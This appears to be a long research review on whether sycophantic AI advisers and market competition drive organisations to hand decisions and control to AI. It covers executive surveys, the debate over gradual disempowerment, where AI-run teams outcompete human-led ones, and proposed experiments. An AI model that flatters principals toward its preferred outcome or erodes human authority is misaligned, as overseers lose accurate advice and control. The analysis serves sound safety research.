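Executives' records as forecasters don't settle the matter. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives who predicted higher sales or employment growth for the coming year tended to see it. Their predictions about AI have been less accurate. In the 2024 edition of the IBM Institute for Business Value's CEO survey, nearly half of CEOs expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026. In the 2026 edition, *Rewiring the C-suite*, 10% said it was, though IBM had by then changed its definition of advanced AI from generative AI to AI agents. IBM, which sells AI, surveyed 2,000 CEOs in 33 geographies for that edition between February and April 2026.

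### Buying AI and automating other people's work

Plenty of evidence shows that executives want to buy AI, but much of it comes from companies that would profit from the purchases. BCG, which sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 CEOs, for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). It found that companies planned to double their AI spending in 2026, to about 1.7% of revenue, and that 94% would keep investing even if AI produced no financial return within the year.

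BCG also found that 72% of the CEOs were the main decision-maker on AI at their company, twice the share a year earlier, and that CEOs had more conviction about AI than the executives around them. This supports the view that enthusiasm is concentrated among those who decide. But based on their answers, BCG put about 70% of the CEOs in a group it describes as investing only where value is evident and risk is low. Some CEOs, especially in the West, also said they were investing because they feared falling behind, which is different from wanting what AI does.

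RSM's *The AI gap between leadership belief and employee confidence* (2026) comes closer to measuring a wish to automate. RSM, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, described two imaginary leaders and asked people which they identified with. Smith is "all-in" on AI, using it to automate and streamline work while moving people to higher-value skills. Jones is more cautious, prefers to invest in people and doubts that heavy AI deployment is wise. 61% identified with Smith and 30% with Jones. 85% also agreed that their organisation's leaders were more enthusiastic about AI than its employees.

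This majority is less impressive given who was surveyed. For *The Middle Market Has Embraced AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), RSM surveyed 1,030 managers in the US and Canada who had some influence over technology spending. All worked at organisations that already used AI, so the sample left out anyone who had kept it out. RSM also excluded government and nonprofit organisations, which include many hospitals. The description of Smith is also flattering, since it promises staff better work. Smith might have won fewer votes if the description had him automating work and then dismissing people.

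Evidence from Accenture, which also sells AI consulting, points the other way but is easy to misread. Accenture (2026) surveyed 3,000 senior leaders in July and August 2026 and described them as "more measured about the year ahead", referring to growth and hiring. Since January, the share expecting their domestic revenue to grow had fallen from 90% to 71%, and the share expecting to hire more from 74% to 61%.

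Their plans for AI changed less. In the summer survey, 75% intended to increase AI investment over the next 12 months, compared with 86% in Accenture's survey at the start of the year, as reported by the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources. Part of that fall may come from a change in who answered, because the minimum company revenue was $500 million in the spring edition of Accenture's *Pulse of Change* (2026) and $300 million in the summer one.

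Results have also been disappointing. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that 23% of companies in Accenture's July results saw business value from AI that they could report to a board, down from 32% earlier in the year. A similar measure in the summer survey was 25%. Most leaders still planned to spend more, so their desire to buy AI seems fairly resistant to bad news. Only 20%, though, were deploying AI agents across business functions, so much of this spending may go on tools that people use while keeping their jobs and their authority.

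Judging by these surveys, the hospital director is probably at least mildly keen to buy software and have it take over paperwork, both of which she already does. The surveys provide little evidence about whether she would want the supplier to remove the nurse's sign-off, as it has offered to do.

### Handing over decisions

There is less evidence about handing over decisions, and small differences in wording matter a great deal. IBM found that 64% of CEOs were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input, but a CEO who reads an AI system's analysis and then decides has delegated at most the analysis.

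IBM also asked the CEOs what share of operational decisions AI makes without human intervention. They estimated that it was already 25% at their organisations and expected it to reach 48% by 2030. The CEOs supplied these figures from memory, and it is hard to know what they counted as one decision. If software changes 10,000 prices overnight, that could be 10,000 decisions or one. IBM's current examples include updating prices, allocating stock and rerouting shipments. Its examples for the next few years include workforce scheduling, which the hospital's supplier wants to automate.

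BCG cites a lower figure from a 2025 survey of 2,102 people that it ran with *MIT Sloan Management Review*. About 10% said that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisation to a large extent, and 35% expected this within three years.

Almost none of these decisions belong to the CEO. When software reroutes a lorry, it replaces a dispatcher's judgement, and when it sets the staffing plan, it replaces the senior nurse's. The director might gain control if she can adjust the software's targets more easily than she can persuade the nurses. Someone in charge can therefore be keen to hand over other people's decisions but unwilling to hand over her own. Greenblatt's argument about people wanting to keep power predicts that unwillingness, but it doesn't imply that the director will leave staffing to the nurse.

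Three surveys, all by or for software companies, come nearer to executives' own decisions.

| Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|
| US executives (SAP, 2025) | 38% would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf |
| 900 CEOs worldwide (Dataiku, 2026) | 51% keep humans in the loop for business-critical decisions |
| 800 senior data executives (Dataiku) | 72% would approve an AI agent's critical decisions even if they couldn't review its reasoning |

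The SAP figure comes from Insurance Business' *More than one-third of execs trust AI to make business decisions*, which also reports that 44% of executives would override a decision they had already planned because of AI advice. Following advice that contradicts a plan is nearly the opposite of seeking agreement. If the answers are honest, many executives would let a candid adviser change their minds.

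The CEOs in the Dataiku survey sounded more guarded. Dataiku reports that 34% had AI make recommendations for humans to approve, and that only 4% never asked for a justification of an AI recommendation. Tech Observer adds that 80% questioned or challenged AI outputs before acting on them. CEOs have a reason to answer this way, because few would want to admit to a pollster that they follow AI without checking.

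Human approval may guarantee little. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes data executives who would sign off critical decisions whose reasoning they couldn't inspect. An organisation that does this formally keeps a human in the loop but has handed the decision to the AI. The senior nurse would be in the same position if the software's plan arrived without an explanation five minutes before the night shift started.

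Other evidence suggests that executives see the risk. In BCG's January survey, 41% of executives listed a lack of control over, or understanding of, AI decisions among their three main worries, down seven points from a year before. The decision to delegate may also rest with a board that is keener on AI than the chief executive. Rework, a business software company, reports a later BCG survey in which 61% of CEOs said their boards were moving faster on AI than the company's strategy justified, and 35% said boards overestimated how far AI could replace human judgement. A hospital director who shared that view would be reluctant to delegate in an institution that was keen to.

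### Aversion to algorithms

Psychologists have long studied people's reluctance to let algorithms decide, which Dietvorst and co-authors (2015) named *algorithm aversion*. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it continues to outperform humans.

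Suppose the staffing software leaves a ward two nurses short on a bank holiday. The director might turn against it, although the nurses' own plans had left wards short more often. If she then consulted a sycophantic adviser, it would support her overreaction, whereas a candid one would give her the error rates for the software and the nurses' plans.

Logg and co-authors (2019) later found the opposite tendency, with people giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. The two findings are compatible, because the aversion Dietvorst described follows a visible error, and someone weighing advice from an unfamiliar algorithm may not have seen one. Differences between tasks also help to reconcile the findings, since people rely less on algorithms for tasks they see as subjective, and they resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect what is unique about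 their case. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes rules for when organisations should let AI decide, cites evidence that people use algorithms differently depending on how recommendations are presented.

If people become averse to software because they see it make mistakes, their reluctance may come too late to prevent delegation. The director would sign the contract before the software had made any mistakes on her wards. By the time she turned against it, the nurses who could write a plan by hand might have left. Nobody has tested whether this happens in organisations.

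Some people dislike handing over their choices even when delegation works. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, discusses experiments in which people let artificial agents play a game for them. In the game, a group must reach a shared target to avoid a collective loss. The review calls the results promising, yet most participants said afterwards that they would prefer to play the game themselves. The review suggests this may be because some players ended up with much more than others. Feeling cheated could have been enough to make people want control back.

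### What people want to keep for themselves

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults how much of various everyday activities they would want an AI system to do. Each person considered one activity from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, work and mental health, and imagined a system that could do it completely.

| Amount of the activity | Share of answers |
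|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Preferences were fairly balanced, leaning slightly towards more automation, but varied by subject. People wanted AI to do the whole activity in 25% of answers about communication, 11% about work and 10% about mental health. On average, they trusted a human worker and a human-AI team about equally, and an AI agent working alone less.

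These people were probably keener on AI than the general public. All of them had used it before, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Wheeler and colleagues, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The participants also weren't executives, and the activities were their own. People who prefer to do something themselves, such as writing a diary, may still be happy to automate other people's work, such as invoicing.

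People's general attitude to AI did not clearly predict how much of an activity they wanted to hand over, after controlling for several factors, including how much they trusted the agent with that activity. That trust was the strongest predictor, and general enthusiasm may still matter by raising it. People who expected savings tended to want more automation, and those who worried that life would become less fulfilling tended to want less. If executives are similar, a survey showing that the director likes AI would not help much to predict what she wants to do about the nurse's sign-off unless it also measured how much she trusts this software to staff a ward.

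Wheeler and colleagues interpret people's written comments as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a human keeps final authority. One person wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". This is close to the hospital's present arrangement. But the comments support this interpretation only weakly. Requests for help or collaboration appeared in 66% of usable comments, requests for the AI to carry out the activity in 48%, and explicit requests to keep review, approval or final say in only 9%. People may have taken their own authority for granted, since the question was how the AI should do the task, or they may not have thought about it.

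Wheeler and colleagues describe Shao and co-authors' audit of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. The nurses at the hospital might well agree, but they would count towards the average leaning only if they had a say in the contract.

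EY, another firm that sells consulting, surveyed the public and found that 16% of people had used AI that acted for them without intervention in the previous six months. The preference for such systems was strongest in familiar, low-risk situations.

### Who asks an AI adviser, and about what

Advice can only affect people who ask for it, so what matters is how principals who consult an AI already lean. If principals who are reluctant to delegate don't consult one, the group that receives advice will be keener to delegate than principals as a whole.

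Suppose that five directors are keen to delegate, at 0.4, and five are reluctant, at −0.4, and that a very sycophantic adviser has a gain of 1.5. If all ten consult it, their average position doesn't change. If three of the reluctant directors never ask, the average of the ten rises by 0.06, although the adviser has no directional bias. With the ordinary chatbot's gain of 0.8, the average would instead fall by about 0.02, because more keen directors than reluctant ones would hear opposing arguments. When fewer reluctant directors than keen ones ask, the average therefore moves in whichever direction the adviser moves the keen ones.

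Surveys show that many executives use AI little or not at all. Yotzov and colleagues found that 28% of executives never used AI in a typical working week and another 41% used it for up to an hour. Firms with older directors used AI less, and chief executives used it more than finance chiefs did. Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, found that 60% of executives regularly used AI to support decisions. The share of executives who never use AI at work is falling quickly, and in the UK it fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year.

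It is less clear that people who don't use AI are the ones reluctant to delegate to it. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for an activity wanted to automate more of it, which fits the idea. But the difference was small, about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Using AI may make people keener to automate, keen people may use AI more, or both may be true. Nobody seems to have asked executives both how often they consult AI and whether they want to delegate decisions to it.

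Enthusiasm for delegating to AI doesn't always go with using it. Zillman's article describes executives who reward employees for using AI, or track their use of it, but barely use it themselves. A chief executive like this is keen to automate other people's tasks, but he would receive no sycophantic advice unless an assistant asked a chatbot on his behalf. A director who distrusts automated staffing may still use a chatbot every day to draft letters, and could easily ask it about the supplier's offer while it was open.

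The suggestion that people bring plans to act more often than plans to refrain is conjecture, though it has some logic. A director who wants the new system has to write a business case, justify a budget and persuade nurses, and she could ask for help with each, while a director who doesn't want it can delete the supplier's email. Most of the management requests in Okumura's experiment presupposed going ahead with AI, but Okumura wrote them, so they aren't evidence of what managers usually ask.

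Refusing to delegate also takes work in some organisations. If the board has already asked for automated staffing, the reluctant director needs a paper explaining why the hospital should wait, figures on the software's errors and an answer for the finance committee. The office manager with the AI agent needs instructions for switching it off. Either might spend longer with an AI adviser than a colleague who goes along with the plan would.

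## Does competition favour those who delegate?

Delegation to AI could spread even if most principals were reluctant and no AI adviser flattered them. If organisations that delegate grow faster than the rest, they will make up a growing share of the economy without anyone changing their mind. This is *selection*, in which some organisations grow or survive at the expense of others because of how they behave.

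Greenblatt expects people to ask AI systems for advice and to refuse arrangements that would take away their power. The hospital director might do both, hearing a candid forecast and keeping the nurse's sign-off, and still see her hospital shrink. Over ten years, she might lose her patients to the private clinic across town, which leaves staffing to software and charges less.

### Two teams and one survivor

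David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, put this objection to Greenblatt as a thought experiment in the comments on the paper. Two teams of people and AI systems, A and B, both start with their humans in charge. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask for the same thing, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in charge.

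A's AI may choose any plan, while B's AI may choose only plans that keep people in charge, so B's best plan for winning can be at most as good as A's. The size of the gap depends on how much power a team gives up by insisting on human control.

Krueger thinks organisations that delegate to AI will have a large advantage because people are so slow. Once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, he argues, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for its people to decide will be destroying itself. He also expects leaders who turn down a powerful but risky arrangement to lose their positions to leaders who accept it. In a podcast that Robert Wilbin summarises, Duvenaud similarly argues that ordinary competition creates a race to the bottom even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you.

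Greenblatt thought the model was reasonable but wanted to change some details. He asked why only one team should survive. If B instead ends the week somewhat weaker than A, it matters a great deal whether B weakens again the next week or weakens only once.

He also argued that B might lose almost nothing. If B's AI is aligned, it can pursue power exactly as A's AI does and still defer to B's people about how the resources are eventually used. Keeping those people alive would take a tiny fraction of the resources, so B would win almost half the time even if the winner took everything. Slow human meetings matter less on this view, because Greenblatt never suggested that people would take advice *instead of* letting AI run their organisations. The director could let software decide every shift and still ask an adviser each year whether she could take control back.

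B's chances fall further if nobody has solved alignment. Greenblatt imagines two AI companies, with B starting at a random point between three months behind its rival and three months ahead. B spends one month on safety work, which has perhaps a 50% chance of success. B wins only if it starts more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, and the safety work succeeds, so its overall chance is 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six. Greenblatt would blame this heavy loss on misaligned AI, which he regards as a different problem from gradual disempowerment.

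He suspected that they really disagreed about how long caution remains a disadvantage. He expects it to set a cautious team back once, after which the team will have AI systems that help keep later ones aligned. Krueger expects the disadvantage to recur. Krueger writes that even an AI that does what people want might offer to build a successor that would let them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and some people would accept. If a team accepted that offer seven times and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48%. Checking each system properly would continue to take a lot of resources, so teams that skipped the checks would keep gaining on teams that did them.

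Other parts of the discussion were about replacing workers, which is separate from losing control. One commenter compared a company that spends $10,000 a month on one human and five AI workers with one that spends the same on ten AI workers, and concluded that investors would choose the second. That is a good reason to expect tasks to move to AI, but it doesn't show that the second company has no human owner. Greenblatt's view is compatible with nearly everyone being out of work while some people remain in control.

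The hospital's costs suggest the same distinction. Writing a staffing plan by hand takes hours, while reading and signing a draft might take a senior nurse ten minutes. Keeping the director's power to switch the software off takes no time until she uses it. Competition on cost should therefore give the hospital much more reason to delegate the drafting than the sign-off, and might give it almost no reason to give up her final authority. Krueger's argument about speed would matter more if a ten-minute wait harmed the hospital, as it could harm a firm that trades shares.

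### Whether leaders would protect their own power

Greenblatt's confidence depends on people in charge wanting power for themselves. Kulveit replied that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institution more than they direct it. They pursue some of their own interests but also respond to pressure and do what keeps the company growing or the state strong. In return, they get status, money and a share of the power. He thinks this bargain is mostly subconscious, so a leader can sincerely believe she is doing what seems best.

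If he is right, a candid forecast might not change the director's decision. She could learn that the supplier's contract will enrich the hospital but weaken her own position, and still sign it because she thinks a good director puts the hospital first.

A selfish leader might also agree to hand over power. In reply to Davidson's notes, one of the paper's authors suggested that leaders may accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI takes over afterwards. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because a leader who loses power now will have none to protect later.

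Kulveit develops the point about institutions in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. If everyone had an AI aligned to them personally, companies and governments would have AI systems too, and could spend far more on running them. At present a person can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains. That would no longer be true if the person had a cheap model and the company had the best one it could buy. Kulveit adds that a company's AI systems could easily share information and strategy, whereas those of separate individuals would serve different goals.

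Kulveit concedes that personal AI systems would help somewhat, and that nobody has a good theory of how AI systems of unequal power bargain with each other. A commenter objected that the AI systems of people with similar values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Neither side has experimental evidence. Kulveit's argument does explain how an organisation could survive while the people who nominally run it lose their say, as happens to team A.

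A cautious leader can also lose her job before her organisation loses to a rival. Half of the chief executives in BCG's survey believed that their job depended on getting AI right. A board that agreed might quickly replace a hospital director who was reluctant to use AI with one who was keen to, even if the hospital had lost no patients to its rivals.

### How quickly faster growth adds up

Biologists say that selection needs variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies those conditions to AI agents that compete for resources. For competition to favour delegation, organisations would have to differ in how much they delegate, keep those habits from one period to the next, and grow faster *because* they delegate.

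Suppose delegating organisations start with 20% of a market and grow 5% faster than the others each period. For every unit of business that the others have, the delegators start with 0.25 (20/80). That ratio rises by a factor of 1.05 each period, and they hold half the market when it reaches 1:

0.25 × 1.05^t = 1, so t = ln 4 / ln 1.05 ≈ 28

In an invented example, delegators who start with a 20% share and have a 5% advantage every period reach half in about 28 periods. With a 1% advantage, they take about 139. If the 5% advantage came only once, their share would rise to 20.8% and stay there, which is why Greenblatt and Krueger's disagreement about recurring costs matters so much.

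The simulated market also had a neutral version with no incentives, in which agents still varied and passed on their traits, but success didn't affect which agents multiplied. Comparing the two versions separates the effects of selection from changes that would have happened anyway. Among organisations, too, delegation could become common without competition favouring it, simply because suppliers ship their software with it switched on.

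*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a mathematical model in which people can either play a game themselves or delegate to an agent. Choosing a ready-made agent proved most beneficial in the long run. The model uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones become more common, and it allows for mistakes both by people who play for themselves and by people who program an agent. But the players in this game are a group trying to avoid a shared loss, so the model applies only loosely to hospitals that compete for patients.

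### Copying and changing back

Organisations can also switch. Suppose that each period a fraction a of those that don't delegate start doing so, and a fraction r of those that do delegate stop. The share that delegates settles where the two flows balance:

long-run share = a / (a + r)

If adoption and reversal are equally likely, the long-run share of delegators is 50%, whether both are common or both are rare. If the probability of adoption (a) is 0.20 and that of reversal (r) is 0.05, the long-run share is 80%. Starting from 20%, delegators would become a majority in the third period. Faster growth alone would take about 28 periods. With these numbers, delegation spreads far more quickly through directors copying one another than through bankruptcies.

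Neither calculation includes an adviser who could flatter, so although both show that delegation may grow, neither is evidence that sycophancy makes it grow. Measuring how much sycophancy contributes would require comparing flattering advice with candid advice while keeping rivals, prices and technology the same.

The table does this with invented rates. Under candid advice, the adoption rate is fixed at 0.20 and the reversal rate at 0.05, while the effect of flattery varies.

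| | Adoption | Reversal | Long-run share | First period with a majority, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid advice | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 3 |
| Flattery halves reversals | 0.20 | 0.025 | 89% | 3 |
| Flattery halves adoption | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% | 7 |
| Flattery halves both | 0.10 | 0.025 | 80% | 6 |

Flattery would reduce reversals if keen directors who had already signed kept hearing that the early problems were normal, and it would reduce adoption if reluctant directors kept hearing that they were wise to wait. If both effects are equally strong, the long-run share that delegates doesn't change, but it takes longer to reach.

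In the row where flattery halves reversals, the share of organisations that delegate rises from 20% to 89%. Sycophancy accounts for 9 of those 69 percentage points, though someone who saw only the rise might attribute all of it to sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's results look most like the last row, since people on both sides changed their choices less with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. But their participants had three minutes to reconsider, while a director may have years to reconsider a contract.

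### Investing from fear of rivals

Competition can change behaviour before anyone gains or loses a customer, because people act on what they expect their rivals to do. APMdigest's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* covers IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which 64% said the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The surveyed executives also said only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return.

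Despite their fear of falling behind, only 37% of respondents thought it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" about technology. The question about falling behind also wasn't limited to AI. Companies that sell AI have reasons to encourage this fear. In the foreword to the survey report, IBM's vice chairman wrote that leaders who aren't using AI and their own data to move forward have made a conscious decision not to compete.

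BCG's regional figures suggest that some executives invest in AI without much faith in the result. About three-quarters of chief executives in India and Greater China were confident that AI would pay off, compared with 52% in the US and 44% in the UK. Western chief executives were also more likely to be investing out of fear or pressure.

This makes it harder to divide principals into keen and reluctant. A director may dislike automated staffing but feel she has to accept it, because her wish to survive outweighs her other wishes. If she says that the rival clinic is pulling ahead, a sycophantic adviser will probably accept this and help her catch up, whereas a candid one would ask how she knows.

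Fear of rivals is therefore one of the more plausible ways for flattery to add to the effect of competition. Advice can change how much money the director thinks the clinic saves, even though it can't change the actual savings.

### What adopters have gained so far

Executives report small gains from AI so far. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, reports that about 70% of firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia had adopted it. Yet nine in ten executives surveyed said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

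In a survey of more than 4,000 chief executives by PwC (2026), which sells consulting, 12% said AI had both cut costs and raised revenue. The accountancy publication AB magazine reports that 56% in the same survey had seen neither benefit.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, consisting mainly of subscriptions. They think revenue is probably lagging behind adoption, as it did with earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. If so, today's figures understate the advantage that delegators will eventually have.

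The evidence from company records is also mixed. A study of EU and US firms between 2019 and 2024, listed in a table in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%. The gain was concentrated in large firms and came through capital deepening, meaning investment in more equipment or software per worker. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large US companies that used AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. That comparison can't establish cause, because firms with less productive staff may be the most attracted to AI.

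A 4% rise in productivity is also a much weaker advantage than the 5% in the selection example, because the 5% recurs every period. If adopters became 4% larger once and then grew at the same rate as everyone else, their share would rise from 20% to 20.6%. It would keep rising only if the gain kept growing, or if adopters reinvested it and pulled further ahead. The concentration of gains in large firms could help, since those firms already have more customers and more money to invest.

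One French study in the same table found that AI use made productivity growth more volatile, mainly at firms that bought their AI, as the director would, instead of developing it. Greater volatility among buyers would produce more striking successes for worried competitors to copy, and also more failures, which get less publicity. The study used 2019 data and covered only predictive AI, so its findings may not apply to current chatbots and agents.

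These figures mostly measure general AI adoption, much of which is help with tasks. None isolates what happens when an organisation lets AI make decisions without human approval. Krueger's prediction holds only if human control is a handicap, and nobody seems to have measured whether it is.

### Companies that changed their minds

Some organisations have taken work back from AI. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that relying on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. Klarna reversed only part of its delegation, and still uses AI for routine enquiries (*Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, IBTimes UK).

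Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, quotes a Ford vice president who said the company had mistakenly thought AI and its own design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. In the same week, Ford came top among mainstream brands in a well-known survey of new-car quality. This suggests bringing people back can be good for business, though many other things affect a car's quality. Ford hasn't said that it dismissed all 350 because of AI, and IBTimes UK notes that some came from Ford's suppliers.

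Surveys suggest that these companies aren't alone. In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% said that their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked to return* gives the same percentage from Orgvue, a workforce planning company, but only among organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI. Robert Half and Orgvue both have a commercial interest in employers who regret cutting staff.

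Using Orgvue's figure in the formula for the long-run share probably overstates the reversal rate, because an employer that rehires a few people may still use more AI than before. If all the rehiring had taken place within two years and had completely undone the delegation, about 18% of delegators would have reversed each year. With yearly adoption of 0.20, the long-run share would then be about 53%, well below the 80% in the example.

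Other reversals may go unreported. In KSL's version of Bussewitz's story, Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, said that shareholders may have loved the original cuts, so companies admit quietly that they weren't ready. Shareholders' approval gives executives a reason to delay a reversal even if all their advisers, human and AI, are candid. A flattering adviser would lengthen the delay by helping them explain why the next version will work.

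Changing back also requires people who can do the work. Among the managers in Robert Half's survey whose organisations had rehired, 40% said AI couldn't replace the former employees' institutional knowledge or understanding of context. Most US workers in a survey for SHL would consider returning after a layoff, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise. The hospital could probably persuade a nurse who had moved to the clinic to come back for more money, but it would have more trouble with one who had retired.

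### When flattery protects reluctance

Flattery could keep a reluctant principal from delegating until she loses out to competitors who do. Suppose the staffing software is safer and cheaper. A candid adviser would tell the director so, and she might sign while she still had the bargaining power to insist on a clause letting her take back control. If her adviser were sycophantic, it might tell her every year that she was right to refuse, while she lost patients to the clinic that used the software.

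In the selection example, if flattery prevents every reluctant organisation from switching, delegators take about 28 periods to reach half the market. If candid advice persuaded 5% of the reluctant organisations to switch each period, delegators would take about 7. Flattery would therefore slow delegation but not stop it, because the organisations it kept from switching would still be shrinking.

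A director who is keen to delegate faces the opposite risk if the software is worse than the nurses. Her adviser makes excuses for the software until the hospital runs out of money and a more sceptical rival takes over. In both cases, flattery leaves the market to correct a mistake that candid advice could have corrected sooner and more cheaply. The market is bad at correcting mistakes about control, because a hospital may have excellent finances for years after its director loses the ability to overrule the software.

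Without competitors, a principal who is reluctant to delegate can stay that way indefinitely. A tax office doesn't lose taxpayers to a more automated tax office, and the only hospital within fifty miles will keep most of its patients even if its staffing costs too much. In such organisations, an adviser that keeps praising caution could keep delegation below the level the evidence supports for as long as the same people are in charge.

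Public bodies still face some comparison. A health ministry can see that one hospital spends more on overtime than its neighbours, and may cut that hospital's budget, replace its director or merge it with a hospital that has already signed the supplier's contract.

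## What evidence would settle the question

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment measured how advice moves people who lean in opposite directions, but none of their decisions was about delegating to AI. Research on delegation mostly leaves out advice. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in a negotiation game. It cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, few of which let anyone formally hand over a decision. No study seems to have followed people from their initial leaning, through a conversation with an AI adviser, to a real decision about how much authority to give up.

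Four kinds of study would fill most of this gap. The table shows the expected result of each if sycophancy only amplifies what people already want, and the expected result if it favours delegation in practice.

| | If sycophancy only amplifies | If it favours delegation in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test on models | Equal support for keen and reluctant principals, and no preference for AI over a human contractor | Possibly the same, or more support for keen principals or for AI |
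| Experiment on principals | Keen principals move towards delegating, and reluctant ones move away by as much | More principals delegate after ordinary AI advice than after candid advice |
| Experiment with competition | Rivalry may increase delegation, but ordinary advice adds nothing to the increase | Ordinary advice adds more delegation when participants have rivals |
| Field evidence | Sycophantic advice prolongs refusals as much as it prolongs delegation | Mostly keen principals ask, and those with more sycophantic advisers reverse less often |

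The view that sycophancy favours delegation is harder to refute, because the push could come from a majority who are keen to delegate or from competition. Even if a test showed no bias in the models, either explanation could still be true.

### A test on models

The cheapest study would need no human participants. Researchers would describe the supplier's offer to AI models as the hospital director might, varying a few sentences that show her leaning. In one version she thinks the offer looks excellent, in another she feels uneasy about it, and in a third she hasn't formed a view. The price, the software's error record, the contract terms, the length of the message and the final question would stay the same. Each model would answer every version many times and rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly it recommends dropping the nurse's sign-off.

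A matching set of messages would replace the software with a human contractor. The contractor would also set the staffing plan without the nurse's approval, at the same price and with the same error record. An adviser that favours action in general would support both offers, but one that favours AI would rate the software higher. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Keen director | Undecided director | Reluctant director |
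|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 75 | 60 | 45 |
| Human contractor | 65 | 50 | 35 |

In this example, the score moves 15 points towards whichever leaning a director reveals, so the adviser is equally sycophantic to both directors. It also rates the software 10 points above the contractor throughout, which suggests a bias towards AI. If the reluctant director's score for the software were 60 instead of 45, the adviser would be agreeing only with the keen director, which would refute the claim that sycophancy amplifies both leanings equally. If the swings were equal and there were no gap between the software's and the contractor's scores, that would refute the claim that models themselves push people towards AI.

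The contractor is an imperfect match for the AI because he can fall ill or resign, and he can explain a decision to the nurses. Part of a 10-point gap might therefore reflect good judgement. Researchers should also test every message with both a good error record and a bad one, since a candid adviser's scores should change only with the record.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with simulated company boards. GPT-4o played board members with one of four attitudes to AI, and the boards voted on proposals to transfer executive authority to AI agents and on ordinary operational changes. Some proposals contained a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations, that a reader could find in the text, so the right vote was known.

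| Board members' attitude | Approval of AI delegation minus approval of ordinary proposals |
|---|---|
| Trust AI | +15.8 points |
| Use AI pragmatically, without a clear view on trusting it | +17.1 points |
| Don't mention AI | +0.6 points |
| Sceptical of AI | −5.4 points |

The two middle rows are both reasonable ways to portray an undecided principal, yet they differ by more than 16 points. Testing only the pragmatic version would show a clear bias towards AI, while testing only the version that doesn't mention AI would show almost none. The model test should therefore include several undecided directors. Mao and colleagues' results don't measure sycophancy, because every board received the same analysis from an AI adviser and only the simulated decision-makers differed.

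Other wording choices could matter as much. Romasanta and colleagues found that models favor augmentation over automation, so the messages should describe the offer both as adopting AI and as automating the nurse's approval. Researchers should ask for both a rating and a choice, because the older models that Bo and colleagues tested rated human experts higher but bet on algorithms.

A model may also respond differently to a scripted message than it would in a real conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the £97 prize, and it assigned the whole amount to charity in all 20 attempts. When the same model advised real participants and suggested a donation, the average suggestion was about £37, close to what human advisers suggested. A model that firmly opposed dropping the sign-off in a scripted test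 might likewise object less strongly after ten minutes with a director who wanted to drop it. A better test would continue the conversation for several turns, using messages from real managers where possible.

Anyone who pays for access to the models could run this test within weeks, but the result might not hold for later models. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension investments, found that GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios than GPT-4o did. Researchers would have to repeat the test as new models appeared, and only the developers can be sure of having access to the old models and to the hidden instructions in their products.

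### An experiment on people with authority

To find out whether an AI's agreement changes people's decisions, researchers could recruit managers of clinics, schools and small firms and offer each a real system, such as software that orders supplies. The manager would decide whether a staff member must approve each order, and the researchers would carry out that decision.

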